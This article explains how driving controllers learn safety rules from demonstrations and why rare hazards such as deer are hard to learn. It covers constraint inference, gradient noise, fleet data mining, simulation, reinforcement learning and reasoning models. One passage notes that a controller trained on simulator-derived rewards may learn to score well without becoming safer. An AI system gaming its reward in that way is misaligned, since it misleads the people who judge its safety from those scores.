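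Suppose a driver who wants to arrive quickly comes up behind a braking car and slows down, even though holding the same speed would save time. A program that knows the driver wants a short trip can infer that a rule probably forbids the faster action. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a rule shared across tasks with a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. People easily forget to write such rules down because any human helper would already know them.

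Chou, Berenson and Ozay had earlier turned the same idea into a search in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). If an expert takes the most efficient safe route, any more efficient route must break a rule. Their program samples more efficient routes, then looks for a set of unsafe places with at least one on every sampled route and none on the demonstrated routes. In one example, any of the 25 squares in a grid could be unsafe, which gives about 34 million combinations. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the more efficient routes reduced them to three. The program couldn't narrow these down further because no more efficient route passes through only one of the two squares still in doubt.

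How well a program can infer a driver's safety rules depends on how well it knows what the driver wants. A driver who hangs back may be obeying a rule about distance or may just dislike hard braking. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, note that these explanations are hard to tell apart, so their method assumes the driver's goal is known, as do Chou's and Kim's methods. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a way to learn drivers' preferences and constraints together. It divides drivers into groups with different preferences, such as a short route or a scenic one, and looks for the limits that all the groups share.

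### One rule for many tasks

Kim and colleagues describe learning as a game between two programs, one that trains policies and one that proposes constraints. A policy specifies how to choose an action in every situation. Each round of the game has three steps.

1. The constraint player proposes a constraint *c*, which assigns a penalty to each action in each situation.
2. The policy player trains the policy that collects the most reward while incurring no more penalty than the expert.
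3. The constraint player compares all the policies so far with the expert, and proposes the constraint that most separates them.

Write *J*(*π*, *r*) for the average total reward that a policy *π* collects during a task, *J*(*π*, *c*) for its average total penalty, and *π*ᴱ for the expert's policy. The game looks for the policy with the highest reward *J*(*π*, *r*) that satisfies

*J*(*π*, *c*) ≤ *J*(*π*ᴱ, *c*) for every candidate constraint *c*

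In driving, the first policy might tailgate at five metres, because nothing yet penalises it. If the expert never comes closer than 30 metres, the constraint player can penalise gaps of five metres without penalising the expert. The next policy might follow at 15 metres, and a stricter constraint would then penalise that too. The game continues until no candidate constraint penalises the policy much more than the expert, who has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from the game leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The remaining safety gap shrinks with more rounds.

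With only one task, however, the constraint player can succeed by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. If the recordings show a single commute with no left turns, the rule may forbid left turns. In the multi-task version, the policy player trains a separate policy for each task, but one constraint has to fit all of them, and the constraint player may not propose one that any expert breaks. If another driver turns left, the constraint can't forbid left turns, but it can still include the rule about following distance, which every careful driver obeys.

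### Ten tasks in a maze

Kim and colleagues tested this version on a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, in a maze, not on cars. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. In each of ten tasks, it had to travel from the left side of the maze to a different square in the right-hand column. The experts were programs that had been given the wall locations, and the learning program had to infer the walls from their routes.

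The program approximately recovered the walls when it learned from all ten tasks together. Its policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round, though it took longer to map the walls. When it learned from only one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten routes. Learning a separate rule from each task and then combining the ten, by averaging them or taking the strictest value, didn't work either. The combined rules drew on the same ten tasks, so the improvement came from fitting one rule to all the recordings at once.

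In simpler tests with one task each, the ant had to obey either a speed limit or a boundary line. The program recovered the limits almost exactly, but only after Kim and colleagues had narrowed the candidates to straight-line rules about speed or position. Their adaptation of Chou's method did much worse. They had to replace its sampling of whole routes, which is impractical for tasks of more than 1,000 steps, so the comparison is mainly evidence that the older method is hard to scale up.

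A shared rule is easier to learn in a maze, because the walls stay in place and ten routes can pass most of them. Deer, by contrast, are on the road in very few drives.

### A guarantee about the average task

Kim and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks that the program has never seen. It assumes that old and new tasks come independently from the same distribution, that the true constraint *c*\* is among the candidates, and that the experts obey it on average. If the program sees enough tasks, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* one of the constraints it proposes leads to policies for which

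average over tasks of [*J*(*π*, *c*\*) − *J*(*π*ᴱ, *c*\*)] ≤ (*ε̄* + 3*ε*)*T*

Here *T* is the number of time steps in a task, and the penalty at each step lies between −1 and 1. The term *ε̄* is the error from stopping the game after a limited number of rounds, and *ε* is the error from seeing a limited number of tasks. The learned policies break the true rule only slightly more than the experts do, averaged over all the tasks that might come up. Their average reward falls short of the experts' by at most 2*εT*.

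The number of tasks that the proof requires grows in proportion to

log(*N* / *δ*) × (2*T*)² / *ε*²

where *N* is the number of candidate constraints. Doubling the number of candidates adds little, but halving *ε* takes four times as many tasks.

Kim and colleagues chose an average because recovering the exact constraint takes far more data. Their condition for exact recovery requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of situation and action, and each expert must give up reward to stay within the limit. A crude driving model with 100 distances, 100 speeds and 10 levels of braking would need 100,000 such experts.

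Their paper doesn't apply the guarantee to cars, but the guarantee's consequences for a rare hazard follow from the formulas. If each drive is a task and a deer is on the road in a fraction *p* of drives, the chance that *n* drives include no deer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a commuter who meets two deer in 500 drives, *p* is 1 in 250, so 750 drives give a 95% chance of recording at least one. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, as it might be for a taxi in a city centre, reaching the same chance takes 30,000 drives.

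One deer in the recordings isn't enough for the guarantee to cover deer. Suppose the learned controller drives as safely as the experts except that it hits every deer. Even if each drive with a deer has the largest penalty difference the scale allows, 2*T*, the average over all drives is only 2*pT*. The guarantee rules out this controller only if 2*p* is larger than *ε̄* + 3*ε*, so *ε* must be less than two thirds of *p*. A crash that lasts a few time steps adds much less than 2*T*, so *ε* must then be even smaller.

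With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *ε* at 0.001, the guarantee allows an average excess of 0.003*T*. The controller hits every deer, but this adds at most 0.0002*T*, so it still meets the guarantee by a wide margin.

The next table compares the number of drives needed to record a hazard once with the guarantee's factor 1/*ε*², with *ε* = *p*. The full requirement is larger because the formula multiplies this factor by the terms for *T*, *N* and *δ*.

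| Share of drives with the hazard | Drives for a 95% chance of one appearance | 1/*ε*² when *ε* = *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 100 |
| 1 in 250 | about 750 | 62,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 million |

The right-hand column probably overstates the difficulty. The formula gives a sufficient number of tasks, not the smallest, and its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how rare an event is. With an inequality designed for rare events, the number of tasks could grow at a rate closer to 1/*p* than 1/*p*². The middle column is a more basic limit, because no inequality can help a program that has never recorded a deer.

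### Forbidding too much

A program trained on recordings without deer may learn a rule that ignores deer, or one that forbids the right response to them. For example, careful drivers almost never brake hard on an apparently empty road, so the program might infer a rule against it. A controller following that rule would be unable to stop for a deer.

Kim and colleagues explain how training can encourage this mistake. Many methods reward policies for varied behaviour, so the policies try every possible action at least occasionally. The constraint player then does best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it was dangerous. More varied demonstrations reduce the problem, but only for behaviour that at least one expert shows.

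The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is deliberately cautious. It treats unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the controller to mixtures of what the demonstrators did, so it doesn't need to know what they wanted. Kim and colleagues object that a controller confined to replaying old behaviour can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues report that their constraints led to safe driving and transferred safely to different tasks and environments. Both groups could be right if the new tasks resembled mixtures of the old ones, but an emergency stop for a deer isn't a mixture of ordinary drives.

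As Kim and colleagues point out, the data can't distinguish between two constraints that differ only in situations the expert never encounters. For example, "keep a stopping distance from any vehicle" and "keep a stopping distance from anything in the lane" require the same behaviour whenever only vehicles are in the lane, so even a million such drives would fit both rules equally well. How the controller responds to a deer then depends on which candidate rules its designers included and which one the program happens to select.

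### Tests with recorded traffic

Researchers have tried constraint learning on real traffic, mostly with rules about speed and distance. They often use HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German highways. Gaurav and colleagues used it to learn which combinations of speed and gap drivers treat as acceptable. Their learned constraint forbade less of what the drivers actually did than constraints from two older methods. However, it is a "soft" constraint, which has to hold only on average across drives, so a controller can satisfy it and still follow too closely on some of them.

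*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a HighD benchmark that limits a car's speed to 40 m/s and requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards than other methods on these tests. However, a car can meet both limits and still follow too closely to be safe. At 40 m/s it covers 20 metres in half a second, and the following-distance formula, with the values used earlier, requires about 60 metres behind a car at the same speed.

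Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learned a constraint from the inD recordings, which include intersections, and also tested it on highways and roundabouts. They report no violations, but they measured violations against the same constraint that their planner enforces. This shows that the planner obeys the constraint, but not that the constraint is safe. They set by hand the limit most relevant to rear-end collisions, a minimum of 10 metres to the vehicle in front. The learned part covers obstacles and driving habits that are harder to write down.

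Other work tries to learn constraints with fewer requirements. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024) adds constraint learning to a controller that copies recorded drivers, without a simulator or a known reward, and reports better driving when the controller's own actions determine what happens next. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe recordings. Their program learns how a robot moves, generates behaviour near the demonstrations that would earn more reward, and treats it as evidence of what the rule forbids. In simulation, it recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also learn from fixed recordings. Because the generated behaviour stays near the demonstrations, the program probably still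 couldn't learn about deer from recordings without them.

Rules about the order of events are harder to learn. One example is "after one deer crosses, stay slow in case another follows", where the right speed depends on what happened several seconds earlier. *ILCL* (2025), a study of robots that must do things in a set sequence, used the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues for comparison. On two of the study's four tasks, that method earned high rewards largely by ignoring the constraint.

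### From braking cars to deer

A controller could learn to avoid deer without waiting for recordings of them if a rule learned from cars also worked for deer. A learned rule can cover both if, like the following-distance formula, it depends on distance and closing speed (how fast the gap is shrinking) and not on the type of object.

A rule based only on the vehicle's own speed and the gap, like the one that Gaurav and colleagues learned, isn't enough. Suppose a program learns from flowing traffic that 30 metres is a safe gap at 25 m/s, which is true behind a car moving at the same speed. If the controller allows the same gap to a standing deer, responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², the vehicle hits the deer at about 18.6 m/s (42 mph). Under the formula's assumptions, it needed a gap of 69 metres. A rule could distinguish the two cases by closing speed, which is zero for the car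 and 25 m/s for the deer.

The recordings also have to include high closing speeds. Drivers seldom close quickly on a moving car, but they do when they reach the back of a stationary queue. So the most useful common example for learning to handle a deer standing in the lane is a driver approaching a stopped car, rather than following one that brakes. But a deer may be harder to see from far away than a queue, and it can jump sideways.

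Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning finds the set of situations in which a crash has become unavoidable, not just the obstacle itself, because a safe expert avoids all of them. This set depends on how the vehicle moves. For a deer in a lane that the vehicle can't leave, it includes being 30 metres away at 25 m/s, since stopping takes 39 metres even with immediate braking at 8 m/s².

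That set depends on how well the vehicle can brake and steer. Qadri and colleagues showed this with a simulated car-like robot that drove around a round obstacle in about 200 tasks. The sluggish version had a larger forbidden region than the agile one, so a rule learned from a sluggish vehicle would make an agile one needlessly cautious. They suggest learning rules from features that don't depend on the vehicle. By the same reasoning, the set also depends on how the object ahead can move, although their experiment used a fixed obstacle. A deer that can bolt into the lane makes a crash unavoidable in situations where a parked car wouldn't, so a rule learned from traffic queues would omit those situations.

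*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows what can happen when a learned controller's response depends on the type of object. It tested seven other learned controllers in a driving simulator, pairing each familiar route with one that had the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar change. None used inverse constraint learning, but most had learned from demonstrations in the same simulator.

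In one group of tests, the controllers had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The four best controllers lost an average of only 7.2% of their combined score for driving quality and success. Two of them were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. One tended to label an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs, so it could fail to respond safely to a deer whose legs are hidden by grass.

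Rules for following cars transferred badly to people. When a small group of people walked along the lane, the controllers often drove too close and hit them when they paused. One controller collided in 87% of the tests, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It often reported following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. A rule about distance and closing speed would have applied to the walkers as it would to a very slow vehicle, if the sensors detected them.

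A general safety check can compensate for some of these gaps. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) added one to a trained controller without changing the controller. On the unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, and the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. This supports using shared rules for unfamiliar hazards, but on another benchmark, with scenarios the controller knew well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

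Researchers can also stage rare hazards. For *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018), Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues asked 24 people to drive a simulator past parked vans and trucks that might hide a pedestrian. A pedestrian stepped out 30% of the time, and all but one of the drivers hit a pedestrian at least once. The researchers used only the crash-free runs to learn limits on speed and position relative to the parked vehicle, so that the limits would still apply if the vehicle were parked elsewhere.

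Tall grass can hide a deer in much the same way, and a simulator could provide hundreds of examples in a day. The learned limits also extended to several hazards in a row, although Parashar and colleagues judged those results by inspecting the planned paths, not by measuring crashes. The method couldn't handle heavily overlapping hazards because people treat a cluster differently from a single hazard, and this would be a problem when several deer cross together.

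## Why are rare hazards hard to learn from driving data, and what helps?

A controller can have deer in its training data and still not learn to handle them. Most controllers that learn from recordings are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the network processes a small batch of recorded clips, and the training program measures how much its output differs from what the driver did. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Engineers call this procedure stochastic gradient descent.

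If one clip in 10,000 includes a deer and each batch has 1,000 clips, about 90% of batches contain no deer. Training steps on those batches adjust the network without any information about deer. When a deer appears, it is usually in only one of the batch's 1,000 clips.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the curse of rarity. They divide the training data into routine and safety-critical samples and compare two estimates of the gradient, one that uses every sample and one that sets the contribution of routine samples to zero. If the routine contributions average to zero, both estimates are right on average. But if safety-critical samples are a share *p* of the data, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/*p* times that of the second. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the first estimate's typical error is at least 100 times as large.

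The proof assumes that routine and critical samples produce gradients of equal size. The critical samples then account for only a share *p* of the total squared gradient, and the rest is noise. Liu and Feng say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the variance is ten times higher for an event that is ten times rarer.

It is reasonable to assume that each training example changes the network's parameters by about the same amount at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network gets everything wrong. The assumption is less obviously right later, because a network that already drives well on empty roads should have little left to learn from them.

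Liu and Feng report that routine samples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as vehicles get safer, because they encounter fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

Liu and Feng point out in their 2022 preprint of the same title that the network must be trained on near misses as well as crashes, so that training can reward the right response and penalise the wrong one. For deer, that means using recordings of vehicles that stopped in time and of vehicles that didn't.

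### Signal and noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, explain why the learning signal from routine driving can stay noisy throughout training. Many situations have more than one right action, but each recording shows only one. A driver who comes up behind a slower car may overtake or stay back. Even after a network has learned that both are fine, each new recording still shifts it towards whichever one that driver chose.

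The mathematical model is a small network that sorts examples into two classes. Nine in ten examples are of one common type, for which both answers are equally correct and the label is chosen at random. The rest are rare examples, each with one correct answer, such as a deer standing in the lane when the vehicle has room to stop. The argument concerns one rare example, which makes up a share *p* of the data, over *T* training steps.

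1. The rare example appears about *pT* times. Its answer is always the same, so every appearance moves the network in the same direction and the signal grows as *pT*.
2. Most other steps move the network towards a randomly chosen answer to the common example. These moves cancel on average but not exactly. They add up like a random walk, which typically ends about √*T* from its starting point after *T* steps.
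3. This drift spreads over the *d* dimensions of the input. The part that disturbs what the network has learned about the rare example is therefore about √(*T*/*d*).
4. Dividing the signal by the noise gives *pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*).
5. The network learns the rare example reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

*T* ≈ 1 / (*d p*²)

Learning a hazard that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. The table shows this for *d* = 1,000, an illustrative value, and leaves out constant factors.

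| Share of examples with the hazard | Training steps needed | Appearances of the hazard in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

A rarer hazard takes longer to appear, and it also has to appear more times before the network learns it, because more noise builds up between appearances. The resulting factor of 1/*p*² comes from the training procedure itself. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also contained this factor, but a tighter proof might remove it there.

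### From one hazard to the whole tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the analysis from one hazard to many by using the power law for the long tail, with *β* as the exponent called *a* earlier. Suppose the network has learned every hazard down to a certain rank and fails on all the rarer ones. Its error is then the combined share of those rarer hazards, which shrinks in proportion to rank¹⁻ᵝ when *β* is above 1.

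With *β* = 1.25, halving the error means learning 16 times as many hazards, because 16 to the power 0.25 is 2. The rarest of these is 32 times rarer than the rarest one learned before, because 16 to the power 1.25 is 32. By the 1/*p*² rule, learning it takes 32², or 1,024, times as many steps. In general,

error ∝ *T* ^ −(*β* − 1)/2*β*

which gives an exponent of 0.1 for *β* = 1.25. The next table compares this with a network that has no noise to overcome and learns each hazard after a fixed number of appearances.

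| *β* | Exponent with noise | Extra training to halve the error | Exponent without noise | Extra training to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 1,024 times | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 4.2 million times | 0.09 | 2,048 times |

Noise makes the problem much worse, but progress on a heavy tail is slow even without it. This argument depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which Liu and Feng consider inessential. They attribute the difficulty to the combination of rare dangerous events and the vast number of variables in a driving environment. The two positions are compatible, because rarity helps determine how hard a hazard is to learn, and the tail's shape determines how many such hazards remain.

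### Does the argument fit driving?

In the model, learning some hazards doesn't help with others, because each rare example has its own direction in the input and its answer can be picked at random. Real hazards have more in common, so a network that has learned to brake for a stopped car has less to learn about a deer standing in the lane. How much less depends on the network, as the *Fail2Drive* tests with unfamiliar animals showed.

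Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe the result as an information-theoretic limit, which would apply to any learning method, but their derivation covers only stochastic gradient descent. In their model, a program that stored each rare example could return the right answer after encountering that example once.

Even with gradient descent, the noise might fade during training. In the solution Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, each of the network's internal units for rare examples responds to its own group and stays off for the common type. Gradient descent doesn't adjust the incoming weights of a unit that is off, so once the network reached this solution, common examples could no longer disturb what those units had learned. The noise estimate therefore fits early training best. They conjecture that deeper networks would do worse than their model.

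They link their work to real systems by comparing exponents, which describe how fast error falls as data grows. They say that the "Chinchilla law" for language models, named after a DeepMind model, has an exponent below 0.1, and note that *β* = 1.25 gives about the same value. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), reports exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. These are considerably larger than the exponents in an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which gives 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. Text, like driving, often has several reasonable continuations, so no model can avoid some loss. Part of the difference arises because Hoffmann and colleagues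 first subtract this unavoidable loss, and including it makes the curve look flatter.

With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold reduction takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still a huge amount but less than a trillionth of 10²⁰. The correction supports the theory, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give *β* = 2 as typical of natural language, and their formula then predicts 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. But it weakens the claim that driving must improve as slowly as *T* to the power −0.1, since Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua haven't measured *β* for driving.

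### The case for more driving data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua run Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in its own alternative to collecting more data. Companies with large collections of driving data have evidence for scaling. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Performance improved as a power law in the amount of computing. As the computing budget grew, the best results came from increasing model size 1.5 times as fast as dataset size.

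Waymo also looked at training on the recorded movements of other road users. This could add many rare events to the training data. For example, a Waymo car can record another driver braking for a deer, which provides a demonstration even if the Waymo car doesn't encounter the deer itself.

A large fleet also collects many examples of events that each driver rarely sees. If a million drivers each meet two deer a year, their cars record two million encounters, enough to include deer that bolt, turn back or cross in groups. Liu and Feng describe shadow mode, a method Tesla has proposed for finding such moments. The software compares its own decisions with the human driver's and flags events of interest.

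However, collecting more recordings doesn't raise the share that show deer, so a model trained on all of them in proportion still gets a weak signal about deer. The returns from more data can also shrink quickly. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the average distance between a small model's predicted path and the recorded one fell from 1.016 to 0.880 metres when the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 clips, but only to 0.874 metres with 2 million. NVIDIA kept the model size and number of training steps fixed, which probably limited the gain from the largest dataset. The test also covered driving in general, so it doesn't show how much the extra clips helped with rare hazards.

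Mobileye's alternative also depends on a fleet, because it involves searching millions of hours of recorded driving. The dispute is mostly about how to use the recordings.

### Finding and repeating rare clips

The simplest remedy is to raise *p* by putting more rare clips in the training set. Under the signal-to-noise formula, raising the share of deer clips from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 10,000. Copying ten deer clips thousands of times would have the same effect on *p*, but the network might learn little beyond those ten deer. The developer has to find new clips, and a large fleet helps with that.

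*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's programs search its driving logs for rare hazards, using rules and a language model that can interpret images. From one set of 6.4 million miles, the programs selected 6,888, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The public dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Animals on the road belong to a category called "foreign object debris", along with furniture, broken glass and flooded roads.

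Further training on these clips helped a little. Xu and colleagues score a planned path by comparing it with three paths that human experts rated from 0 to 10. Their baseline model's score on a set of similar clips rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after the training. Using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39.

All of these tests used recorded data, where the model's plan doesn't affect what happens next. The scoring is also too coarse to judge an emergency stop. At ordinary road speeds, a plan gets the full rating if, after three seconds, it is within 4 metres of the rated path along the direction of travel. If the path experts rated best stopped 2 metres short of a deer, a plan that ended 2 metres beyond the deer's position could get the same score.

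Developers without a fleet can use dashcam videos. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned such videos into 4,244 three-dimensional scenes of road works in 17 US cities. Further training on these scenes cut a model's sideways error by 65% on recorded drives it hadn't seen. This gain is much larger than Waymo's, but it is for one kind of hazard with a specific problem, where cones and barriers shift the lane from its position on the map.

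Ghosh and colleagues also tested planners in simulation, giving them the exact positions of all objects. Three planners trained on ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5. One of the learned planners collided in 52% of the tests, compared with 2% for the planner with hand-written rules. These results favour shared safety rules over learning from ordinary driving alone, although even the best planner handled road works poorly.

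### Training on failures that have a name

Mobileye's alternative is a more targeted form of mining that adapts boosting, an older technique in which a program finds the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and retrains the model. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains that ordinary boosting works badly on driving data because a few mislabelled clips can dominate the training. Ordinary boosting also can't go beyond the examples in the training set.

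Their version, scenario boosting, gives weight to kinds of scene instead of single clips. If *θ* stands for the network's parameters and *G*(*s*) for a supply of variations on scenario *s*, the aim is to find

min over *θ* of max over *s* of [average loss on *G*(*s*)]

The maximum selects the scenario the network handles worst. Averaging limits the effect of one bad label, because a failure counts only if it persists across many variations.

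An AI agent called Meteor chooses the scenarios.

1. It examines a failure and suggests a cause in words. In one example, a detector seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
2. It searches the database for similar cases, with queries such as "torso visible, no legs".
3. It runs the detector on the results. If the loss is much higher than average, it accepts the explanation.
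4. It passes the clips on for training, and adds generated video if there are too few real ones.

The same process could help with deer. The agent might notice that a controller misses deer in long grass, guess that the hidden legs are the cause, and then collect hundreds of varied clips of deer, cattle and dogs in grass, since a single clip might not change the network much.

Mobileye's post gives no measured results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much safer the method makes a vehicle. The agent also needs a failure to start from, and it can't find one in a kind of scene that its recordings don't contain. And if the loss reflects crashes, the worst scenario may be one that no controller could handle, such as a deer that leaps out five metres ahead. Unless engineers removed that scenario from the list, the method would keep selecting it as the one with the highest loss, even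 though more training on it would achieve nothing.

### Detecting any obstacle

A vehicle can detect that something is in its way without recognising it as a deer. In occupancy prediction, a network divides the space around the vehicle into cells and estimates whether each one is free or filled, so stopped cars, fallen branches, mattresses and deer all help train the same output. If deer appear in 1 clip in 10,000 but some solid object blocks the lane in 1 in 100, the relevant *p* is 100 times larger, and the number of steps given by the formula is 10,000 times smaller.

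Occupancy should also be less noisy than a driver's choices, because a cell is either filled or free whatever the driver does. Lidar can often supply the right answer without human labelling. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list occupancy among the methods that improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but don't say by how much.

The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In the *Fail2Drive* simulations, some controllers misclassified or ignored unfamiliar animals, a mistake that matters less if the controller brakes for any solid object. But a controller can't use occupancy alone to distinguish a rock from an empty bag, or to predict that a deer on the roadside might run into the lane, so it still needs some ability to recognize objects.

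### Practice in simulation

A controller that only copies recorded drivers learns what to do in the situations those drivers got into. If it brakes for a deer slightly later than they did, it soon gets closer to the deer than any of them did and has no example to follow. In simulation, it can practise responding from that position.

*RoaD* (2025) describes a controller that drives in a simulator NVIDIA researchers built from real recordings, then trains on its own simulated drives as if they were demonstrations. In simulation, the controller's driving score rose by 41% and its collisions fell by 54%.

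Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the controller try different actions and learn from a reward formula that scores the outcomes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, a free system in which the controller sees a simulated scene, acts, and sees how its action changes the scene. Developers could put a deer in every run, so *p* would no longer depend on how often deer appear on real roads.

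One of the supported methods has the controller attempt the same situation several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Attempts that score above average become more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the controller learns nothing from them. This could easily happen with deer. When one steps out 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, every attempt at braking ends in a crash.

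The reward therefore has to reflect how bad an outcome is. The collision term in *Alpamayo-R1*'s reward depends only on whether a crash occurs. It is the same for hitting the deer at 17 m/s as at 25 m/s, although the slower crash has less than half the energy. A penalty that grows with impact speed would fix this.

NVIDIA's announcement doesn't report how much AlpaGym improves driving. According to NVIDIA's guide, developers build the rewards from the simulator's own measures, so a controller may learn to score well without becoming safer in ways those measures don't capture. A similar problem affects Waymo's public competition, where *Poutine*, the highest-scoring method that Xu and colleagues describe, used the competition's score as its reward. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works particularly well when the reward matches the final test, but driving on real roads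 has no such score to train on.

### Generated scenes

Recordings of rare hazards provide only a limited number of scenes for simulators, but developers can now generate video of events that no camera recorded. Some use world models, networks that predict how a scene will look after the vehicle acts. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*, NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates rare scenarios in this way. Mobileye uses generated video to show the same scene at night, in rain or in snow.

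Most generators produce ordinary traffic by default. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets the user set a level of danger. The program uses the distances, directions and closing speeds of vehicles and people to plan movements that reach that level, then produces matching video for all the vehicle's cameras. A standard object detection score rose from 18.17 to 30.50, and the images became more realistic. Neither measure shows that a controller trained on the videos drives more safely.

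A generator trained on few examples of deer may also produce deer that look right but move unrealistically, for example by always crossing in a straight line. A controller trained on thousands of such clips would learn to respond to deer that don't behave like real ones. Replaying real recordings avoids this, but a recorded deer follows the same path whatever the vehicle does, while a real one may react to a braking car. AlpaGym uses a learned model of traffic to simulate road users that react to the vehicle.

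### Models that reason before acting

Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. Most can cope with the first deer they meet on the road because they already know what animals are and how they move. Liu and Feng suggest that models trained on huge amounts of text and images could bring similar knowledge to driving, although such models sometimes describe things that aren't there.

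NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is the most thoroughly documented attempt. It takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what the vehicle should do and why, and then plans a path for the next six seconds. For example, it might write that the vehicle should slow down because a deer is walking towards the lane. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 training clips with explanations that link a visible cause to a driving decision.

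The results depend on the type of test. In the table, the comparison model had the same training clips but no explanations.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data: path error, ordinary clips | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Recorded data: path error, difficult clips | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulation: runs in which the vehicle left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulation: runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
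| Simulation: distance between events, counting only close encounters that were its fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

On recorded data, reasoning reduced prediction error more on difficult clips than on ordinary ones, which is consistent with it making up for missing examples. However, the error was measured only for whichever of six predicted paths was closest to the one actually driven, so a model that predicted one path braking for a deer and five driving into it would score well.

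The simulation had only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, so the drop in close encounters from 4% to 3% is a difference of about one scenario, far too small to show an effect. The model stayed on the road more often, but the distance between events barely changed when the count included only close encounters that were the model's fault.

NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention. This shows that the model can run in a real car, but NVIDIA gives no mileage or failure rate, so the drive doesn't show that it handles rare hazards better than other models.

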